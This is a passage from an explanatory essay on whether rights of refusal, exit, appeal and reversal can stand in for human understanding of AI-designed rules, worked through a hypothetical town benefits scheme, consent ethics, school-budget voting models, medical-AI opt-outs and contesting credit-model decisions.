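# Exit, contestability and reversibility as substitutes for comprehension in AI governance

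## What understanding protects, and what might replace it

In AI governance, exit, contestability and reversibility are protections for people who live under rules they cannot understand. Exit means being able to leave. Contestability means being able to challenge a decision and get a wrong one changed. Reversibility means that someone can undo the decision and its effects. All three are much older than AI. Patients withdraw from drug trials, taxpayers appeal assessments, and legislatures repeal laws. A common justification for holding adults to rules is that they, or people they trust, understood the rules and agreed to them. If an AI system draws up rules that no human can follow, that justification is missing, and rights to refuse, appeal, leave or undo would have to justify the rules instead.

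Suppose a company offers a town of 40,000 people a new benefits scheme that an AI system designed, and the town council has to vote on it. The scheme merges housing aid, disability payments and childcare subsidies into one monthly sum per household. It calculates the sum from several hundred facts about the household and recalculates it as those facts change. In a year-long pilot in two similar towns, fewer families fell behind on rent, at the same total cost. But nobody in the town, including its lawyer and the caseworkers, can say why the scheme pays one household $610 and the household next door $480, and the company's engineers can only point to the pilot.

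The scheme is an *arrangement*, meaning a set of rules, terms or decisions that people live under. The company and its AI system are the *designer*, the more capable party that draws up or runs the arrangement. A resident who lives under it and cannot judge its design is an *affected person*. *Comprehension* means understanding an arrangement well enough to judge whether to accept it, which requires much less than being able to design one.

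### Four jobs that comprehension does

If the town's old rules filled a forty-page booklet, reading it would have served four different purposes. These are easy to confuse because one reading would have served them all.

Before the rules took effect, council members could screen out bad terms. A member might notice a clause that stopped payments to anyone who missed two appointments, think of residents in hospital, and strike it out. Tests replace only part of this, because they cover only the cases that the tester thought of or that came up in the pilot.

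Once the rules applied, residents could spot errors. A mother of three who received the two-child rate could see the mistake by looking at the table. Under the new scheme she can still find out that the designer has the wrong number of children on file, but not that it has given three children the wrong weight, because she does not know what the right weight would be.

Comprehension also let the town hold the designer to account. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether existing theories of government could cover a superintelligent AI system. Following earlier work, Rost breaks accountability into access to an institution's reasoning and actions, a forum that can make it justify its decisions, and consequences if it performs badly. The town could still impose consequences through its contract, for instance by withholding fees. But a council that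 cannot tell a good justification from a bad one will withhold fees more or less at random.

Finally, understanding gave people a reason to accept the result, even when they lost by it. A resident who was refused childcare aid could read that disabled residents came first, disagree, and still see that the decision rested on reasons. The philosopher John Rawls required something like this of legitimate political power, which he thought needs a justification that all citizens can follow. Joseph Raz required less. He held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already had reason to do, which they can judge from its track record alone. But Rost points out that Raz limits this claim to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance for themselves. That limit weakens the case for the town's scheme, because the good pilot results behind it come from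 the company.

Screening, error-spotting and accountability protect people's interests, whereas giving people a reason to accept a scheme bears on whether its designer has any right to decide. A scheme could leave every household better off without settling whether the designer had that right. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "knows best" to "may rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

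### The safeguards, and the jobs they might take over

*Refusal* is declining an arrangement before it applies; an *opt-out* is a standing right to do so. *Exit* is leaving an arrangement and its obligations after they have begun to apply. *Voice*, which the economist Albert Hirschman paired with exit, is trying to change an arrangement from within by complaint, protest or vote. *Contestability*, which is narrower than voice, is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. A suggestion box provides voice without contestability. *Reversibility* is the degree to which someone can undo a decision and its effects, including how much money and effort that takes and how long it remains possible. The town could cancel its contract after a year, but that would not give an evicted family its old apartment back.

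The value of refusal and exit depends on the *fallback*, which is what a person has left after refusing or leaving. Economists call it the outside option. A resident who opts out of the town's new scheme risks little if the old one is still open, but has no rent money if the town has closed it. *Consent in organ transplantation*, a review of law and guidelines, identifies a similar limit in medicine, where informed consent does not by itself create options for people who have none.

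*Domination* means being exposed to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the usual example of a slaveholder who chooses to leave the enslaved alone. Its more recent example is warehouse and delivery work in which software assigns workloads and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, typically with no way for them to contest what it does. A designer that could cut any household's payment at will would dominate the town's residents even if it always paid them generously.

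| Safeguard | Job it might take over | What the person still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Screening out bad terms | Roughly how the offer compares with the fallback |
| Exit | Screening, but after a trial; some pressure on the designer | Whether life under the arrangement is going badly, and whether the arrangement is the cause |
| Voice | Holding the designer to account | What to complain about, and whom to press |
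| Contestability | Spotting and correcting errors | That a decision exists, and some ground for thinking it wrong |
| Reversibility | Limiting the damage from errors that screening missed | That something has gone wrong, while there is still time to undo it |

None of these rights works for a person who knows nothing. They reduce how much people need to understand, and they shift what people need to understand from how the arrangement works to what it does to them. This helps because a tenant can tell that she is behind on rent without knowing how the scheme works. But it also makes all the rights depend on people's ability to recognize those effects. Rost argues that when the gap in ability between rulers and ruled is moderate, checks such as accountability and contestability can fail separately, so one can compensate for another. When the gap is extreme, they begin to fail together because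 they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. If the residents cannot tell whether the scheme is harming them, every protection in the table is at risk at once.

The table has no entry for giving people a reason to accept the result. A right to leave may give them one, or it may only make an unjustified arrangement easier to bear.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

There are two reasons why nobody in the town might be able to follow the scheme. The first is *opacity*, where people could follow the reasoning if someone disclosed or interpreted it. The company may be keeping the formula secret, or the formula may sit inside a model that engineers have not yet learned to interpret. The second is *incomprehensibility*, where the town could not follow why the scheme treats households as it does even with every line of code, every number and unlimited time with the engineers.

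The town can respond to opacity by demanding disclosure, hiring an auditor or refusing to buy until the company explains itself. These steps produce many documents but do little to remedy incomprehensibility, and they may even do harm if a fluent summary persuades people that they understand something they do not.

It can be hard to tell whether a system is incomprehensible or merely opaque. Rost notes that current methods for looking inside large AI models pick out individual features but do not yet explain decisions, so reasoning that looks incomprehensible today may turn out to have been only opaque. The answer also depends on who needs to understand the system and how soon. A team of economists might work out the scheme in two years, which is too late for a claimant with thirty days to appeal.

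Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those who are governed. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might repair two of these by keeping the authority's scope limited and helping it hold up under stress. For the other two, the lack of reasons that citizens can follow and the domination that comes with a permanent gap in ability, Rost thinks the theory itself is missing. The argument is conceptual and concerns a system that does not exist. It does not show that cognitive comparability would fail in a town's benefits scheme, only that disclosure will not help if it does.

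### Consent that can be withdrawn

Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, since patients routinely agree to things they cannot evaluate. The orthodox answer is that they must understand enough of what they are agreeing to. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (2025) recounts that the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, required research subjects to have "sufficient understanding" of a study's nature, purpose and risks. Research ethics still requires understanding. *The Ethics of Decentralized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* describes valid consent as an autonomous authorization based on comprehension of the relevant information. On this view, the residents cannot validly consent to the scheme, even if they could easily leave it.

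The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), argued that this requires more of consent than it can provide. People consent to an action under a particular description, and their consent does not extend to everything the description implies. O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill says the parents were logically right, even though organs consist of tissue. Longer forms cannot make consent completely specific, because a description can always include more detail, and at some point the detail overwhelms the reader.

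O'Neill therefore starts from the purpose of consent, which is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Two kinds of control can provide this. Patients should receive a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more layer by layer, so that they can check for deception. They should also be able to withdraw their consent, and know that they can, so that they can check for coercion. Patients with both kinds of control have "in effect a veto over what is done".

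This is the philosophical basis for the idea that a right to leave might substitute for understanding. Even some people who share O'Neill's starting point criticize it. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, accepts the attack on the standard account of autonomy and consent but finds the more modest replacement inadequate. Ordinary judgment seems to fall between the two camps. In an experiment reported in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), people rated the validity of a woman's consent to donating eggs for research on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad, and 4.87 when she had received none. Ratings rose with more information, but broad information was enough for participants to call the consent valid. The experiment varied only what the woman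 was told, so it doesn't show how her understanding would affect the ratings.

O'Neill's right to withdraw applies in the town whether or not anyone understands the scheme, but layered information works only down to the level of detail that residents can understand. O'Neill requires that patients can *judge* that nobody is deceiving them, and an incomprehensible design has layers at which no resident could judge anything. The town could still insist on honest, checkable information about effects, such as what a household will receive, how often payments change, and what happens to those who leave. That information is worth having, though it is probably the most that O'Neill's account can offer here.

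O'Neill also acknowledges limits to the approach, and several of them may apply to the benefits scheme. Some acts are irreversible, such as removing an appendix. Public policies such as water standards have to be uniform, so individual consent is useless for choosing them. The benefits scheme resembles a water standard unless the town can run the old scheme beside it, in which case it is more like a drug trial. Prisoners, soldiers and people who depend on others may have the capacity to consent and yet be unable to refuse. Many benefit claimants are in that position, because withdrawing could leave them without money for rent, whereas a research subject who withdraws loses only a place in a study.

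*From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy* (2026) analyses women's forum posts about an examination of the womb. The women's consent depended on believing that the information they received was accurate and that they could withdraw. Some discovered afterwards that there was an alternative nobody had mentioned. Others saw the procedure as the only timely way to get a diagnosis and agreed more out of necessity than preference.

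### A proof that nobody had read

One recent case seems to show that people can do without comprehension altogether. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No human had read it through, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

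For the certification, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, and two of them are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

All of this depends on the short formal statement of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed. Nobody needed to trust or follow the 17 million lines, because people other than the prover had already fixed what the proof had to establish.

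Getting such a statement right is harder than it looks. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any exponent n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For some theorems, the statement alone takes thousands of lines. OpenAI, another AI company, released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

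Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann result. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must give people insight. That understanding may yet come, and mathematicians can wait for it. The proof was never opaque, since every line is public, and five days after its release a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers, which still leaves thirteen hypotheses to be proved.

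The town should borrow part of this method. It could write down that total spending stays within budget, that identical households receive identical sums, and that no household with a disabled member falls below a set amount, then have a computer check the scheme against each requirement. But there is no vetted statement of what a benefits scheme is for, and residents who disagree about whether it should reward work or relieve need won't produce one. The requirements they can agree on will have gaps like the missing zero. A rule that no household may lose money does nothing for a teenager who sleeps on friends' sofas and belongs to no household on file. A proof also stays valid, whereas a scheme that met every requirement in the pilot may fail them two years later, since landlords may raise rents once they learn what it pays. Someone has to notice when that happens, and the people living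 under the scheme are best placed to do so.

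## Refusing or opting out before the arrangement applies

If the town lets each household choose, a resident who cannot understand the new benefits scheme can still refuse it. Suppose the old rules pay her $550 a month. She only has to judge whether she would do better under the new scheme, without needing an opinion on how it calculates payments. If she thinks she wouldn't, she keeps the $550.

Economists call the condition that the offer must meet a *participation constraint*. A person accepts only if

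expected value of the offer ≥ value of the fallback,

where the expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A designer that needs her agreement has to satisfy this however clever its design is. The veto therefore puts a floor under her, and it does so without a court, a regulator or an explanation.

The left-hand side is hard to evaluate because she still has to estimate what the offer will do to her. Suppose the company quotes her $600, with some risk that the scheme later recalculates her payment down to $350. She should accept if she puts that risk at one in ten, which makes the offer worth $575 on average, but refuse if she puts it at one in four, which makes it worth $537.50. The break-even risk is one in five, and her only evidence of whether the real risk is higher or lower is the company's own pilot. She could accept only offers that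 look much better than $550, but then she would turn down some that would have helped her.

The town could spare her the estimate if the company guaranteed that any household that switched would receive at least its old payment for two years. She could then use her bank statement to check that the company had kept the guarantee. Without such a guarantee, she still has to forecast how switching would affect her own household before deciding whether to veto it, and she may not be able to.

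### Why the same veto can be worth less

A right to refuse guarantees people only what they would get if they refused. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when one party makes all the proposals. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a public budget and wants the largest one that will pass. Voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law has already fixed.

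Suppose a single voter wants a school budget of 100 and dislikes deviations equally in both directions. If the fallback is 60, which is 40 too low for her, she will accept anything up to 140, so the setter proposes 140 and gets it. If the fallback is 30, she will accept anything up to 170. In general, a voter who wants *b* and faces a lower fallback *r* will accept up to 2*b* − *r*, so each dollar cut from the fallback adds a dollar to the largest budget the setter can get. In both cases she can use the same veto to block anything worse than the fallback. But with the lower fallback she ends up 70 away from the budget she wants instead of 40, and she can't get 100 because only the setter may propose a budget.

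A new right to refuse can leave people worse off if it comes with a lower fallback. Romer and Rosenthal reached the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that most voters may be better off when the setter can levy some tax without asking them than when every dollar needs their approval. If no approval means no money at all, the setter can threaten voters with closed schools. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that plans then before Congress to review federal programs from a base of zero would strengthen the agencies for the same reason.

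The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want. A school superintendent can only guess, but a designer with several hundred facts about every household might come close to knowing. A school budget is also one number for the whole district, so voters who want more spending than the deciding voter does still gain from it. A designer that makes each household a separate offer could in principle leave every household no better off than if it had refused.

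Researchers could test this in Oregon because each school district's fallback budget depended partly on what it had spent in 1916. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 1971 budget votes in 111 of these districts. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Where the fallback was just below that level, officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher than where it was just above. Closure was a real threat, since failed votes had closed some districts' schools for several months.

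Ladha and colleagues also found that voters behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. A school budget is not hard to understand, but these voters still misjudged what would happen if they voted no, so assessing the right-hand side of the participation constraint also takes knowledge.

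A change in Oregon law provides better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending, in dollar terms, if a budget vote failed. According to *The twilight of the setter?* by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Findings differ across studies and by district size, though. Stevens and Mason (1996) found in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* that large Oregon districts relied on low fallback budgets but used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. Ladha and colleagues had found that aid added to spending instead. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like the model's budget-maximizer, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted.

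### When accepting is voluntary

Suppose the town council lawfully closes the old scheme, and a resident with no other income signs up for the new one. Philosophers disagree about whether she signed up voluntarily.

On Robert Nozick's account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether the resident accepted voluntarily depends on why she had so few options. Other people's choices always limit our options, and Nozick held that this makes our own choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. If the council was entitled to close the old scheme, the resident accepted voluntarily, however desperate she was.

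G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's test got the meaning of force wrong, because it implies that a justly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in prison. Cohen held that people are forced to do something when they have no acceptable alternative, whoever is to blame. *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) adds the example of ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave provided the others stay, but they are not free as a group. An opt-out has the same structure if a service can honor it only because hardly anyone uses it.

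In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz judged autonomy by the whole range of options a person has. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only things like when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island whose every decision is about escaping a wild animal. Both make choices all day, but neither lives autonomously. By this standard, a choice between two versions of the new scheme, or between the scheme and eviction, would add little autonomy.

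The best argument on Nozick's side is that if having no acceptable alternative made consent worthless, nobody with a burst appendix could consent to surgery. Cohen's view can accommodate this case, because the illness can force the patient to accept surgery while her acceptance still authorizes the surgeon, who did not cause the illness and gains no hold over her by treating it. That defense is weaker for a designer that closed off the alternatives itself. Anyone judging the town's opt-out therefore needs to know how the fallback came about as well as how good it is.

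### Refusing AI in medicine

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on the ethics of medical AI, have argued that patients should be able to insist that a physician alone makes their diagnosis and plans their treatment. Their reasons were that physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it, that AI systems may be biased and opaque, and that a patient may reasonably worry about what widespread medical AI will do to society. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they rest the right mainly on the last reason. They see refusing AI as a way for citizens to act on a political concern, provided the concern is rational and the citizens can defend it in terms others could accept.

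*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but objects to that proviso, arguing that a test of rationality would make hospitals judge each patient's ideology or religion. It instead grounds the right in individual autonomy and social pluralism, but holds that a physician need not honor a refusal that would cause unnecessary harm, lead to futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

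Ploug and Holm themselves question how well refusal protects people. A patient who refuses avoids a biased system without correcting it and loses any benefit it would have provided. As the benefits of AI grow, patients may give up the right to refuse in order to get them. Ploug and Holm therefore prefer a right to a second opinion, which could come from an independent AI system.

The participation constraint distinguishes two ways that trade could come about. If AI diagnosis improves while physicians stay as good as they are, more patients will accept it and none of them will be worse off. If physicians get worse because they have stopped practicing diagnosis, patients who refuse AI will get worse care than before. Survey respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* raised this second possibility, asking what a right to refuse would mean once human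 readers of scans had lost the skill or were no longer available. In *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, a focus-group participant considering a decision on someone else's behalf would refuse AI that merely sped things up, but would agree if only the AI could do the job, because "you're kind of forced to".

The hardest question here is who has to keep care without AI available. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish a patient who wants a hospital to stop using a language model on her case from one who wants the hospital to run a separate service without AI. They think the first request has much more moral weight, since the second takes staff, time and money from elsewhere. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a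 clinically reasonable alternative exists. If both are right, the right to refuse will lose its practical value as AI spreads and alternatives disappear, even if it is never formally abolished.

Patients have little legal basis for refusing the use of AI in their care. Neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognizes a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*. Patients in Britain's National Health Service can refuse treatment for any reason, but *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it unclear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyze their tissue samples.

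### California's opt-out

From January 1, 2027, California will require many businesses to offer an opt-out from automated decisions, or a substitute for one. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and to significant decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment. A business falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer probably could not meet the first of these conditions if the system were truly incomprehensible.

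A covered business must give notice no later than when it collects the personal information it plans to feed into the system. The notice must explain how to opt out, state that the business may not retaliate, and describe what kinds of information affect the output and how the business uses it. It must also explain how the business will decide about people who opt out. Someone applying the participation constraint most needs this description of the fallback, but it covers only the process. A mortgage applicant would learn that a loan officer will read her file, but nothing Zweifel-Keegan lists would tell her how long that takes or how often loan officers approve people like her. Even though the lender may not punish her for opting out, a slow alternative can deter her.

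The business may skip the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A person who cannot understand the decision will find an appeal harder to use than an opt-out. She could opt out simply because she preferred the other process, but she can appeal only after the decision has gone against her, and to win she will usually need some reason to think it was wrong.

The rules also allow an employer or a college to offer no opt-out from a system it uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the work, as long as the system serves that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers systems that assign work or set pay. Many people will first face an automated decision in hiring, where these exceptions may leave them no right to refuse it.

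Public benefits are not on California's list. Colorado's new law, which takes effect the same day, covers them. It would give the town's residents a notice, an explanation after an unfavorable decision, and a chance to correct factual errors in their data, but not the opt-out that California provides.

### How many people refuse

Very few people refuse medical AI when they can. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) attending screening in the Aberdeen area opted out of a study of an AI tool. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 43 women opted out of a London trial whose deployment included 9,266 cases.

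The Aberdeen figure is weak evidence of whether women would let AI replace a radiologist. Every woman in that study still had the usual reading by two humans, and the AI could only prompt an extra look, so women risked nothing by accepting it.

People refuse much more often when they are told more. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients at a New York medical center about software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Consent was 81.6% when patients got a brief description and 55.3% when they got details of the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved. The patients were volunteers on a paid research app, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real clinic, but the 26-point drop is large enough to take seriously.

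People also can't decline software they haven't been told about. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 89 of the 141 British general practitioners who were using such software in August 2025 said they routinely asked patients for consent, while the other 52 did not routinely ask. Those who routinely asked reported that at most 10% of patients declined.

Evidence on friction comes mostly from outside AI. An American trial, *WISDOM Randomized Trial Comparing Risk-Based Versus Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, required women who had registered online to complete a consent process. The share who did so rose from 52% in 2017 to 78% in 2023, as the organizers added reminders, clearer instructions and simpler navigation, though other things may also have changed. Still, if paperwork can stop so many people who have volunteered for a trial, it can presumably stop people who want to opt out of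 an arrangement.

Defaults have a less consistent effect. In a randomized trial at a Veterans Affairs medical center, which Radiology Business reported, staff automatically referred half the women for a mammogram and offered the rest one by phone. After 100 days the two groups had completed mammograms at about the same rate, and more of the automatically referred women had canceled. The trial probably understates how strong a default in favor of automated decisions would be, because a patient has to turn up for a mammogram, while an automated decision goes ahead unless she opts out.

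A designer can also require people to opt in. Ten American radiology practices sold AI reading as an optional extra in breast cancer screening, so a woman who did nothing got the ordinary service. Applied Radiology's *Women Will Pay for AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening* reports that detection rates were 43% higher among those who paid. A woman needs this kind of figure to compare the paid service with the ordinary one, but this one combines the effect of the AI with that of an additional expert review and with differences between women who pay and women who don't.

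Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), a browser can send one signal that every covered website must treat as a refusal to have personal data sold or shared. A business may not demand extra information before honoring the signal, and if it knows the customer, it may not treat the signal's later absence as consent. California's model so far covers only the sale and sharing of data, but a similar standing refusal would suit automated decisions too, since people could set it once instead of finding the right form each time.

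### What a reviewer should check

Anyone reviewing the town's opt-out should start by listing the money and services a household would get if it refused. A promise to keep the old scheme open is too vague. Oregon's safety net protected the previous year's spending only in nominal terms, and at 3% inflation a payment frozen at $550 loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years. It is also worth asking a sample of residents what they think would happen if they refused, because Oregon's voters got that wrong.

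The reviewer should then find out who provides the fallback. In Oregon the state constitution set it, so the superintendent could not change it. If the company that designed the new scheme also runs the old one, it can make refusing less attractive at any time. Even a town that runs the old scheme itself needs caseworkers who know the rules, and it will be tempted to lay them off once most households have switched.

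The best way to measure the burden of refusing is to have someone with no connection to the town opt out, count the forms and weeks it takes, and see what arrives the following month. Every refusal also creates work for somebody, and *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI note-taking, finds that the guidance does not fully settle who should do it. The reviewer should get the name of the person responsible for that work, then ask what would happen if a third of the town's households opted out in the same month.

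## What a person needs to know to appeal a decision they cannot follow

Suppose a household stays in the new benefits scheme and its monthly payment falls from $550 to $480. The mother thinks this is wrong and appeals. The reviewer asks her what the mistake is, and she can't say, because nobody knows how the scheme arrived at $480. An appeal is supposed to protect people who cannot understand a decision, but it seems she would have to understand this one to win.

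In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the legal tradition of giving people notice and a fair hearing, and they don't think regulating whole systems can replace this right. But they also consider contestation pointless without an explanation. Someone who gets no notice or explanation of a decision has no basis for challenging it, and a reviewer who trusts machines too much may dismiss her challenge anyway.

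How much she needs to know depends on what kind of appeal the town offers. Kaminski and Urban sort appeals along two axes. One runs from rules, with precise content set in advance, to standards, which somebody interprets afterwards. The other runs from procedure, meaning how the town must handle an appeal, to substance, meaning when the appeal must succeed. This gives four types, which in the town might look like this:

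| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The town answers every appeal within thirty days | The town gives every appeal a fair hearing |
| Substance | The town corrects any payment based on the wrong number of children | The town changes any payment that is unreasonable |

The mother needs to know the least under the substantive rule, where she only has to count her children, and the most under the substantive standard, where she can't show that $480 is unreasonable without some idea of what would be reasonable. The two procedural rights get her a hearing but don't help her work out what to argue.

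Parking fines in Amsterdam show how little an appellant may need to know. Camera cars photograph parked vehicles, and software reads the license plates and checks whether the drivers have paid. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, a human inspector looks at four photos and decides whether to issue a fine. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes a website where drivers can view the images and object. A driver doesn't need to know anything about computer vision to point out that the software misread her plate or that she was unloading a van. She can rely on the photos and on what she knows about the rules and her own actions.

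### Changing yourself or changing the decision

A loan refusal is harder to challenge because it rests on a prediction. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and the bank tells her that it would have approved her if she earned $5,000 more. Computer scientists call this kind of help *recourse*. It presumes the rejection was correct and gives her a way to get a different result next time. To contest the rejection, she needs evidence that it was wrong.

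Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that researchers have defined recourse precisely but have mostly left contestation vague. They begin by distinguishing two senses in which a decision can be wrong.

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches *y*. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, whether or not those aims are good.

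The bank can't observe *y* in advance, so it has to go by features such as income and debt. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank will accept. The *epistemically correct* decision is then

approve if *p*(*x*) > τ, and otherwise reject.

Suppose the bank sets τ at 0.8. If 85% of people with her features repay, approving her is epistemically correct, even if she then fails to repay. If only 70% repay, rejecting her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid. In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of *p* and the data on file for *x*, and both can be wrong.

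Freiesleben and colleagues rank four things a loan applicant might show by how strongly each supports reversing the decision. If she shows that the bank misjudged whether she would repay, the decision is *normatively contestable*. If she shows that it misjudged what her features warrant, the decision is *epistemically contestable*. She might instead show only that the model would decide wrongly about somebody similar to her ("somewhere contestability"), or that its probability estimate is off for somebody similar ("somewhere inaccuracy"). Most models make errors somewhere, so the last two give the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

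### Why explaining the model is not enough

The usual proposal for helping people contest a model's decisions is to explain the model to them. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea with mathematical proofs and with examples from a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. In one example, a model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Here the applicant only had to ask for more, since the model would have approved a loan of 1,382. She could object that two such similar requests deserve the same answer. But if she is right, this shows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and the bank can reply that it should have rejected both.

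Another method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows whether each feature pushes the model's estimate up or down. For this applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so asking for more money raised her estimated chance of repaying. She could object that a larger loan is never easier to repay. If that is true and the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates for applications similar to hers must be wrong. This conclusion is weaker still, because a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision. If the threshold for approval is 0.5 and the model estimates 0.9 when the true probability is 0.55, the estimate is badly off but approval is still correct.

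An *Anchor* is a set of conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer. Suppose the applicant learns that the model rejects nearly everyone like her who wants more than 31 months to repay, and she believes that anyone with large savings should get a loan. If she is right, the model wrongly rejects people who have large savings and want a long loan. But she may not have large savings herself. If she does, and the bank accepts her rule, that rule proves her case without the Anchor.

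All three arguments also depend on her intuitions, which may be wrong. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and a very high income can go with unstable self-employment.

The model that gave a better result for the larger loan was deliberately made too complex. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A better model would produce fewer oddities like this, but any it did produce would prove just as little about the applicant's own case.

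### Three kinds of evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One comes from building other models. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

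Suppose the bank builds 100 equally well-supported models, and 62 of them reject the applicant while 38 approve her. One of the two answers is epistemically correct. If approval is correct, 62 models are wrong about her. If rejection is correct, 38 are. At least 38% of the models are therefore wrong about her whichever answer is correct. If the bank's own model is in effect a random pick from the same pool, the estimated lower bound on the chance of an incorrect decision is

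min(0.62, 0.38) = 0.38.

The theorem behind this assumes that the bank's data about the applicant is accurate and that the models are random draws from the same model-building process, trained on the same data and held to the same level of performance. It also assumes that the bank has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the rest. Estimates from a limited number of models tend to understate the true bound.

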